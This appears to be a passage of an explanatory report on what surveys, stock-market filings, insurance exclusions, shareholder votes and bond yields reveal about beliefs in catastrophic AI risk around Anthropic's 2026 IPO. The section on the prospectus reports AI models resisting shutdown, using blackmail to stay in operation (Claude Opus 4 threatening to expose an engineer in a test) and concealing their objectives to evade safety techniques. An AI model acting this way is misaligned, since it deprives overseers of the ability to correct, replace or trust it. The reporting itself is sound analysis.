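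IST gives most prominence to the finding that 61% of those who answered both questions rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. The comparison is clever because it sets each person's estimate against their own tolerance, so nobody has to decide whose estimate is right. However, "at or above" includes people whose two numbers were equal, who could consistently call the risk barely acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ignore this distinction when they write elsewhere that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their threshold.

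IST recruited participants through professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. It sent 350 invitations and received fewer than a third as many completed surveys. Of those who finished, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Military officers who think AI is overhyped are less likely to be in those networks, and less likely to spend most of an hour answering questions about it.

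Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit that their sample may contain too many people who already think AI is important. In the foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired general claim that the size of the sample was meant to keep it from being "overly biased in either direction". But a larger sample only reduces errors due to chance, not bias from how people were recruited.

The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey, and its head of AI and national security said in the press release that the results should be a "wake up call". IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the survey also asked about benefits, which respondents saw mainly in cybersecurity and intelligence. But a sponsor can still have influence by choosing to fund a survey about catastrophe.

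Some surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a February 2026 survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security software. In it, 96% of more than 1,500 corporate and other security leaders agreed that AI makes defenders faster. The survey also found that attackers were using AI to launch more new kinds of attack than security teams could handle. Both findings help Darktrace's sales, though both may also be true.

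In an IST survey, 87% of respondents agreed that AI can work out sensitive information from public sources, but only 6% ranked this among their top three threats. If IST had asked only whether they agreed, it could have reported widespread concern. Respondents can agree with every statement, but ranking forces them to leave some threats out.

The ranking also gives a better idea of which AI risks worry these people most. Misuse by adversaries was in the top three for 72%, and automated disinformation for 51%. Only 39% chose the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI, the item closest to loss of control. IST showed everyone the options in the same order, which may have helped whichever came first, but that is unlikely to explain the 33-point gap between misuse and the surrender of decisions.

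The officials' written answers suggest that many did not form their views independently of the AI companies. They complained that the government lacks the expertise to check what the companies tell it, and one called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Some of the fear in the survey may therefore come from the executives' own warnings.

The same doubt applies to the respondents' forecasts. Their median guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2032, close to what professional forecasters expect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take this as a sign that AI's abilities have leapt far enough for different groups to notice. But 93% of the respondents already work on AI policy and probably read professional forecasts, so the two groups may not have reached their estimates independently.

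The respondents were not reacting to the summer's incidents, which became public only after the survey closed. Tkeshelashvili is sure those incidents would have changed the results, and suggests using the survey as a baseline. Repeating the same questions would show whether she is right.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

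The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's effects over the rest of the century to be good fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% a year later, while the share who expected them to be bad rose from 35% to 55%. In groups of about 500, each person's answer changes a result by only 0.2 percentage points, so a few unusual answers cannot explain changes this large.

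ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. The warnings may be one, since the second round ran in May and June 2023, soon after the first of that year's two open letters and around the time of the second. Still, officials mostly expected more familiar harms, with 83% expecting more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. If the executives' warnings influenced officials, it was probably by drawing more attention to AI rather than by persuading them of a particular danger.

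People tend to agree with statements in surveys, which could inflate support for regulation. There is some evidence against that here, because the officials did not support every proposal. While 80% backed stricter data privacy rules and 76% backed retraining for workers, 58% rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation. A warning meant to produce a law may therefore convince both parties that there is a problem but leave them divided over the remedy.

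The officials were also not very confident in their opinions. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. The second round is more than three years old, so it is better evidence of how fast officials can change their minds than of what they think today.

### What members of Congress have said

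*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, used AI to assess the views members of Congress have expressed on AI. Anthropic's Claude searched the web for each member's public statements, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about humanity's survival and how much they thought about China. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

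Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The post names 21 who take AGI seriously, 10 of them Republicans, so belief in very powerful AI did not follow party lines at the time. But seven of the 21 were mainly or only worried that China would reach AGI first, and six of those seven were Republicans. Representative Nancy Mace said that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Both accept the executives' claim that AI will be enormously powerful, but Mace's fear is a reason to develop it faster, while Lieu's is a reason to slow down.

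The author calls the scores noisy and, after checking many of the quotations, found at least one small mistake in them. The method would also miss any firm opinions held by members who have said little about AI.

It also leaves out how politicians vote. A reader who works in politics commented that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw to object to. Conversely, the post describes Senator Elissa Slotkin as mostly concerned about losing to China and not about safety, yet in March 2026 she introduced a bill to limit the military's use of AI in lethal force, surveillance and nuclear weapons.

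### From answers to actions

The gap between survey responses and official policy is easier to see in the military. Respondents to the IST survey leaned towards caution, and 47% of those with government experience had served in the Department of Defense. The department's AI strategy, published in January 2026, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

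Some of this gap may come from the sample, since people who join a survey on AI risk are probably more cautious than their colleagues, and many of them have left the government. But some of it may be real. Among the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% wanted mandatory rules to reduce AI risks, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that such agreement in anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for regulation. Officials who want rules but don't call for them publicly put no pressure on Congress.

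Investors behave in a similar way. The Fed report in which 20 of 23 contacts named AI as a risk also found that share prices were still high relative to expected profits, and that hedge funds were borrowing more than at any time since the Fed began collecting the data in 2013. A manager can, without hypocrisy, believe that an AI crash would be terrible but unlikely this year, and one who sells too early may lose clients to those who stayed in. The 23 contacts are a tiny part of the market, and the Fed's summary does not link their answers to their holdings, so outsiders cannot tell whether those who named AI had sold any of their AI shares.

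## Stock-market filings, insurance policies and shareholder votes

Documents such as securities filings and insurance policies show what people commit to when others can hold them to it. A company can end up in court over a careless filing, and an insurer that words a policy loosely may have to pay claims it never expected, whereas people who answer an anonymous survey carelessly lose nothing. These documents aren't necessarily candid, though, since lawyers write them mainly to protect the company.

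Every American prospectus contains a risk disclosure, which lists what could harm the company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus misstated or left out something material, which roughly means something a sensible investor would care about. They need not prove that the company meant to mislead them. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping out a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, so a lawyer would want to include it even if nobody at the company expected it to happen.

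Investors have no reason to sue over a listed risk that never materialized, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. A risk's appearance in a prospectus therefore shows only that someone thought it unwise to leave out. Statements about what has already happened are stronger evidence. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had kept describing privacy failures as merely possible after finding a flaw that exposed users' data. After rulings like that, companies have to be careful about presenting past events as hypothetical risks.

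### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, in June 2026, and published the prospectus on 26 October. Its risk disclosure takes up 93 of 335 pages. The risk disclosure that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also sells AI, published before its own offering in June took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Mint. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts Anthropic's whole filing at 240,000 words, so the risk disclosure is about 30% of it.

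Much of that length is routine. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list includes losing key staff, running short of computing power and local opposition to data centres. The company also depends on a few large customers, five of which supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

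The contrast with SpaceX may also stem partly from what Anthropic's leaders had already said in public. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If Anthropic had left extinction out of its filing, a shareholder suing the company could have quoted its own chief executive in court. His warnings probably made the disclosure longer, which would be one of the few identifiable direct effects of such a warning.

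The most quoted passage is about advanced AI in general. Anthropic wrote of concerns that such systems, without enough safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse them or let them act with great autonomy. Nolan adds that the company acknowledged that these concerns exist "within our organization", which does not necessarily mean that the company itself shares them. None of the passages that Nolan, CBS News and Mint quote includes a numerical estimate of the danger, although Amodei has given one elsewhere.

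In a more specific passage, Anthropic told investors that its models could "resist shutdown" and resort to "blackmail" to stay in operation. In a test the company had published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 read made-up emails and threatened to reveal an engineer's affair unless he dropped his plan to replace it.

Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement could let one model pass its flaws on to the next in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and could produce new models faster than the company could test them. Its models already write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. Anthropic also stated that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". This is better evidence of what Anthropic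 believes than the sentence about humanity, because it describes a problem the company already has and admitting it does not help sales.

Anthropic also presents the same process in the prospectus as a reason to buy the shares. It calls the process a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, which also reports that Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Both descriptions can be true, because if Claude speeds up the work, Anthropic gets better products sooner but has less time to check each one.

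Before Anthropic's filing came out, journalists had wondered how lawyers would describe catastrophic AI risk, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting the language. A commentary in The State of AI argued that securities law assumes the worst outcome is a financial one, and predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic used the word "existential", which the commentary had not expected, but described the danger mostly as something that "could adversely affect our business". Anthropic also noted that an accident at another company could hurt it if the public turned against the whole industry.

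Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects to this translation. He writes that the prospectus covers harms to other people only as they might become costs to Anthropic, mentions overreliance on AI once, and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" and offers his own register of 103 AI risks as a starting point. His complaint is really about the law, since Congress designed the prospectus to protect people who buy shares. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside shareholders' interests, so it would be reasonable to expect more from it than the SEC requires.

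Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". According to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The developers' own warnings could support that allegation because they help to show what the developers knew.

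Anthropic also wrote in its IPO filing that its executives' statements had attracted criticism from influential politicians, and that the consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over government contracts and visas. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Trump had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September, and that Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out. This counts somewhat against the view that the warnings are marketing, since they have brought trouble with the president. That trouble has so far affected little of Anthropic's income, though. NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'* reports that government agencies supply about 1% of its revenue, and its reputation for caution helps it win the business customers who supply much of the rest.

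### Annual reports of other large companies

Listed American companies also disclose risks in their annual reports to the SEC. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies had disclosed at least one material AI risk that year, up from 12% in 2023. The most common was damage to reputation, cited by 38% of companies, while 20% cited cybersecurity.

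For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and many of the passages were generic.

These figures are a poor measure of fear, because lawyers copy one another's wording, and once a few large companies mention AI, leaving it out starts to look like an oversight. Companies have also begun using AI, which gives them new things to disclose. Most are customers of the frontier developers and worry about a chatbot that insults a client or a rival that adopts AI sooner. Hardly any of these worries concern loss of control. A company that lists slow adoption as a risk also has a reason to adopt AI faster.

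### What insurers will and won't cover

Anthropic conceded that it might not be able to insure itself properly, because any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover the losses from a catastrophic AI incident.

Insurers had already started to protect themselves from much smaller losses. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them sell policies that exclude liability from AI. Berkley's exclusion would have ruled out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG had no immediate plans to use its own. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

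The insurers' reasoning depends largely on whether losses arrive separately or together. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, and their losses are unrelated, it can count on paying somewhere around $10 million a year. If all 1,000 instead use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of failing for everyone at once, the average annual cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $1 billion in a year when the model fails. To sell those policies safely, it would need $1 billion in reserve, and few customers would pay premiums high enough to justify that.

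Insurance exclusions for AI are useful evidence because insurers gain nothing from making AI look powerful. Insurers also stand to make less than shareholders from accepting a risk, because they can never earn more than the premium. A shareholder may therefore buy stock in an AI company that an insurer refuses to cover, even if the two agree about the dangers of AI.

Insurers worry mostly about everyday liability, such as faulty advice, defamation and discrimination, multiplied across thousands of customers. They have little reason to consider human extinction, because no claims would follow it. An insurer that excludes AI from its general policies may still sell cover for it separately at a higher price, and Munich Re has offered insurance against the failure of AI systems for years.

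### The offering and its first two weeks

Investors had three weeks to read the prospectus before Anthropic sold its shares. Strong orders let the company set the price at $83, above the $70–78 it had first proposed. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that it sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That valuation includes shares promised to employees and others, so some reports give a lower figure. The banks then exercised an option to buy more shares, which raised the offering's total to $93.5 billion.

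| Date in 2026 | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Anthropic sets the offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 | Trading opens on Nasdaq |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day closes |
| 24 November | $82.78 | Shares slip below the offer price |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price of the first two weeks |
| 3 December | $122.18 | Shares reach a record |

The first-day gain of 17% was unremarkable, since the average American IPO since 1980 has gained a little under 20%, by Ritter's long-running count. But the S&P 500 fell 2% that day, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* noted.

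A first-day gain also doesn't measure how investors responded to the prospectus. They had read the warnings before they placed their orders, so the $83 price already reflected any effect the warnings had. Anthropic's shares had no earlier market price to compare it with.

Analysts gave commercial explanations for the fall in Anthropic's shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions stretched valuations, rising interest rates, cheaper rival models that anyone can download, and insiders who were free to sell early. One analyst worried that slower data-centre construction would slow Anthropic down. None of them mentioned catastrophe, and a slowdown, which Amodei had asked for in September, appeared as a threat to the share price. The shares had recovered by 3 December, when CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump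 fades* reported a six-session rally.

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks the day after the debut. Each sibling's stake is worth over $20 billion, so they sold less than 2% of what they owned. The sales are poor evidence of hidden beliefs about AI, because founders whose wealth had been on paper for years would sell that much whatever they thought.

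### The MisAnthropic Statement

On the day Anthropic set its price, at least 80 scientists, lawyers, campaigners and executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that the company warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

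The Center for AI Safety led the effort, although its own release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says that it "joined" a coalition. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center organised the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center. In 2023, Amodei signed the Center's one-sentence statement about extinction.

The signatories hold opposing views on AI development. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the founders of the campaign group PauseAI want it to stop, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to speed it up. Others include Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, and two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow. A few signatories, among them Verdon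 and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, run companies with an interest in AI, so critics may also have a financial interest in what they say. This is less of a concern for the mathematicians and philosophers who make up much of the list.

Anthropic's prospectus warns about self-improving AI and also uses it as a selling point to investors. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further than accusing the company of doing both. He claimed that its leaders warn in public while "in private, they are pedal to the metal", boasting to prospective investors, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Anthropic may be hypocritical, but it also made the boast in a public filing.

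The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is also largely accurate. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if competitors carried on, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause on its own.

The Center's claim that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York is harder to judge, because a company may ask for changes either to gut a bill or to help it pass, and its opponents and friends will describe the same letter differently. Exame points out that the statement accuses the company over its conduct and is not a technical test of its models. Even if the signatories are right about every broken promise, Claude could be no more dangerous than its rivals.

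Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. On the day trading began, Amodei published a message that addressed the critics' subject without mentioning them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as promising to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. The pacing promise resembles the one Anthropic had dropped in February, except that it names no level of risk and leaves the company to decide how long is necessary. American courts tend to treat such broad assurances as puffery, which shareholders cannot easily sue over.

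City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after Coxon accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, an Anthropic spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That claim compares Anthropic with other developers, so it only partly addressed the signatories, who were asking whether any company should be doing this at all.

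### What shareholders can vote on

Shareholders who worry about AI can sell their shares. In the United States they can also put a proposal to a shareholder vote at the annual meeting, usually asking the company to publish a report. Most such votes don't bind the company, but directors dislike having a third of shareholders publicly oppose them.

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, used shareholder proposals in 2024 to ask companies how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. Its proposal won 37.5% of the votes at Apple in February and 43.3% at Netflix in June. Both results are high for a proposal that management opposed.

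The subject of the proposals explains some of that support. The federation was concerned with workers, discrimination and privacy, and asked only for information. An investor could vote yes simply to learn about a new cost or source of lawsuits. The two results don't show how the same people would vote on a proposal to slow the training of more powerful models, which would cost them money.

The vote would hardly matter at some of the companies building those models. Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, so he would win even if every other shareholder opposed him.

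Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes four of the company's seven directors, while the company's founders hold a special class of shares with extra votes, NDTV reports. The trust cannot easily remove Dario or Daniela Amodei from the board. The seven technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering generally got no voting rights with those shares.

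Anthropic argues that this design protects the company's mission from shareholders who want quick profits. It would work just as well against shareholders who wanted more caution than the founders did. People who bought the shares knew that if they became frightened, they could do little except sell.

### Why investors bought the shares anyway

Investors put more than $100 billion into a company that had told them its kind of technology might end humanity. Perhaps they didn't believe it. They know that lawyers write risk disclosures to be exhaustive, so they may have read the sentence about extinction as a routine precaution, like warnings about hackers and staff turnover. After the shares fell, analysts talked about costs and competitors, which fits this interpretation.

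Investors may also have believed the warnings and bought anyway, because the share price would not reflect the worst losses. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to trade. The share price would also understate the losses from disasters that most people would survive. Suppose a rogue model did $5 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $1.5 trillion. The law limits shareholders' losses to what they have invested, so they could lose at most the $1.5 trillion. If insurers had excluded AI, the victims would bear the other $3.5 trillion. Someone who paid $83 for a share can lose only $83, while the possible gain has no limit.

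Such an investor may also reason that refusing to buy would change nothing, just as the laboratories keep racing because each believes that stopping alone would change nothing. Tegmark urged people to think twice before risking the lives of their loved ones, but one person refusing to buy would not have stopped the offering, and the danger, if real, threatens people whether or not they bought shares.

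The amounts invested are a poor guide to buyers' beliefs, because many had other reasons to buy. Index funds buy automatically. Google and Nvidia, which bought $10 billion of shares each, also earn money when Anthropic spends more on computing, the circular financing that worries the Fed. Google's purchase and the $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD also counted towards earlier commitments, so nearly half of the private sale doesn't show what those companies thought in November.

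The share price can't be used to separate the two explanations either. The shares rose 65% in eight days, from a low of $73.85 to a record of $122.18. If investors had taken 10% off the price for fear of a disaster, the discount would not be detectable among movements that large.

A medium-sized accident would be more informative, such as one in which a rogue AI agent caused a few hundred billion dollars of damage, leading to lawsuits and strict new laws. Shareholders would pay for much of that, so investors who believed the warnings would have reason to sell at the first credible sign of such an accident. Those who had dismissed the warnings would probably hold their shares until the costs came due.

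## What bond yields and stock returns reveal about investors' beliefs

Government bond prices are in some ways better evidence of investors' beliefs about catastrophe than the price of Anthropic's shares. An AI company's share price reflects hopes of profit as well as worries about regulation, competition and much else. A US Treasury bond pays the same amount however AI companies fare. Its price depends largely on how much people value future money compared with money today, and anyone who expected AI to make them rich or kill them would value future money less.

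### Why hope and fear should both raise interest rates

In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish turned this idea into a way of forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If such AI goes well, people will be far richer later, so they have little reason to save now. If it kills everyone, saving is pointless. Either way, people who expect it lend less and try to borrow more, which raises real interest rates.

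Economists express this with the Ramsey rule, which looks like this in plain letters:

r = p + d + g × c

Here r is the real interest rate and p is impatience, the return that people demand for waiting. Chow and colleagues count d, the yearly chance of extinction, as part of impatience. The growth rate of consumption is g, and c is people's aversion to risk, which in this formula also sets how much they dislike having plenty in some years and little in others. The formula multiplies g by c because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. If c is 2 and people expect to consume 1.5% more next year, an extra dollar next year is worth about 3% less to them than a dollar today, so they want an interest rate about 3 percentage points higher before they will lend.

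If impatience is 1%, growth is 1.5% and c is 2, the real interest rate is 1% + 2 × 1.5% = 4%. If investors come to believe that there is a 2% chance of extinction every year, the rate rises to 6%. This change in beliefs alone cuts the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond paying $100 at maturity from $30.83 to $17.41, a loss of about 44%.

A change in growth could move rates much further. Chow and colleagues used 30% a year as their example of the explosive growth some researchers expect from AI. If impatience is 1% and c is 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data they collected.

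Long-term rates in 2022 were far below that. The American 30-year real rate was below zero in March and 1.6% at the end of the year, a month after ChatGPT came out. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%, so its buyers had agreed to lose purchasing power over its life. Chow and colleagues thought that either investors judged transformative AI unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong, in which case traders could easily make $1 trillion in the Treasury market alone. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

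### How well the theory fits the evidence

There is some evidence for the link between growth and interest rates. It is hard to test because most bonds pay fixed sums, so researchers have to estimate what inflation people expected in order to calculate real rates. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that the observations overlap and that growth in the four countries moves together, so there are fewer independent cases than data points. The academic version of their work, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries and finds similar results.

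They had much less evidence on extinction, since nobody has measured how its probability has changed over time, so they turned to people who learn that they may die sooner or later than they thought. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who find out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A person who expects to die early may still save for their children. Extinction would remove that motive too, so widespread fear of it should discourage saving even more.

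The theory does not cover many of the executives' warnings. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster that leaves survivors probably lowers real rates, because people who expect hard times save more. The internet takeover that Amodei described in September is that kind of disaster. An investor who believed him might buy Treasuries, which would push yields down, while an investor who expected extinction would see no point in holding them.

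Another difficulty is that if people think only a small elite in Silicon Valley will become fabulously rich, everyone else may go on saving. Chow and colleagues answer that richer people have more influence on prices, and that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a further objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI makes people better off mainly by creating things that no one can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, people might want to save more to afford them.

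Under this theory, expectations of explosive growth are also much easier to detect than a moderate fear of extinction. If investors accepted the bottom of Amodei's range, a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, and spread it evenly over 20 years, the risk would be about 0.5% a year and would add about half a percentage point to long-term real rates. In 2022 the American 30-year real rate rose by more than three times as much in nine months, while the Fed was fighting inflation. Investors could therefore take Amodei's estimate seriously without anyone being able to tell from the level of interest rates.

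### Why share prices barely register extinction

The price of a share depends on what it would pay in each possible future, how likely that future is, and how much an extra dollar would be worth to the owner in it. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi point out that an extra dollar is worth nothing in a future where everyone is dead, however much money the company has.

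If news persuades investors that there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, a Treasury that pays $100 in ten years loses 10% of its price. A share in an AI company or a bakery also loses 10% if its payments come in ten years. The ratio between any two of these prices therefore stays the same.

An event study would miss this almost completely, because the whole market has fallen as much as the AI company has. In practice, an AI company's shares would fall somewhat further than a bakery's, because more of its profits are decades away and extinction is more likely to come before them. But a rise in interest rates for any other reason would also hurt the AI company more. An unusually large fall in AI shares after a warning, such as the one in September 2026, is therefore better evidence of worries about profits than of fear of extinction.

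Frightening news can even raise the price of an AI company's shares. Suppose the news convinces investors that humanity has a one-in-ten chance of dying out within a decade, but that AI companies will earn 20% more if it survives. The shares are now worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times their old price, an 8% gain. Chow and colleagues conclude that high share prices for chipmakers or for Google's parent company could reflect only hopes that AI will go well, so we can't infer from them whether investors fear that it won't. The effect of those hopes on share prices is also uncertain, because fast growth raises interest rates, which lowers the present value of distant profits.

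Investors who expect extinction would also find it hard to profit from that belief. They can bet that interest rates will rise, but that bet pays off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the profits. An investor who expects others to stay calm until the end would do better to take out a 30-year loan and spend the money. A minority of very worried investors therefore has little reason to trade in a way that moves prices.

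### How yields move when a new model comes out

Interest rates depend on inflation, government borrowing, ageing populations and much else, so the level of yields is a crude guide to beliefs about AI. Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell looked at how yields changed around dates when investors were likely to learn something about AI. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, covered models released in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 revision extended the period, from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to December 2025.

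The study covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the four developers whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which. The companies' main model series had 31 major releases on 30 dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day. One date was in 2022, six were in 2023, seven in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

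Andrews and Farboodi compared yields 30 trading days (about six weeks) before a release with yields up to 30 trading days after it. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. A fall of that size raises the price of a 20-year zero-coupon bond by about 2%. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries and on the bonds of financially solid companies fell too. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more than around randomly chosen dates.

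The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that information leaked, since some outsiders try models early. METR, for instance, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But the Treasury market is one of the largest in the world, so it seems unlikely that a few testers could have moved it two weeks ahead. Rumours and hints from the developer would reach more investors. Because the decline started so early, it may also have had a cause unrelated to the models.

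Another problem is that the windows overlap. There were 16 releases in 2025, each with a window of 61 trading days, so a typical trading day that year fell inside three or four windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that splits each day's change in yields among all the releases whose windows include that day. This assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects add together. They accept that this is imperfect but think ignoring the overlap would be worse.

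### Whether the fall could be luck

Yields move every day, so some set of 30 dates will always look remarkable. Andrews and Farboodi ran a permutation test to estimate how often luck alone would produce such a fall. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates, using as many dates in each year as there were actual releases. The resulting p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases made no difference. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as good evidence.

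That test assumes that each developer picks its release dates independently, but a company may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. Andrews and Farboodi also used a time-shift test, which keeps the release dates in their real order and shifts the history of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test is more cautious, partly because they had to leave out every release after 7 July 2025 to have enough days for the shift.

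Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict events, to tell encouraging releases from disappointing ones. One question on the site asks when a company or researcher will first announce a general AI system that passes a long list of tests. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which they counted as news of faster progress, and later around the time of the other 13.

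The table gives the p-values for windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release, corrected for the number of bonds examined.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

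The evidence is good for about three weeks either side of a release. It is weak for the longer window, which is the basis for the claim that yields stay down for six weeks. The evidence is clearly stronger for the 17 encouraging releases than for the others. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all the releases by how much the forecast moved and by how much yields moved. In the shorter window the two rankings matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the longer window the correlation fell to 0.17, which could easily be chance.

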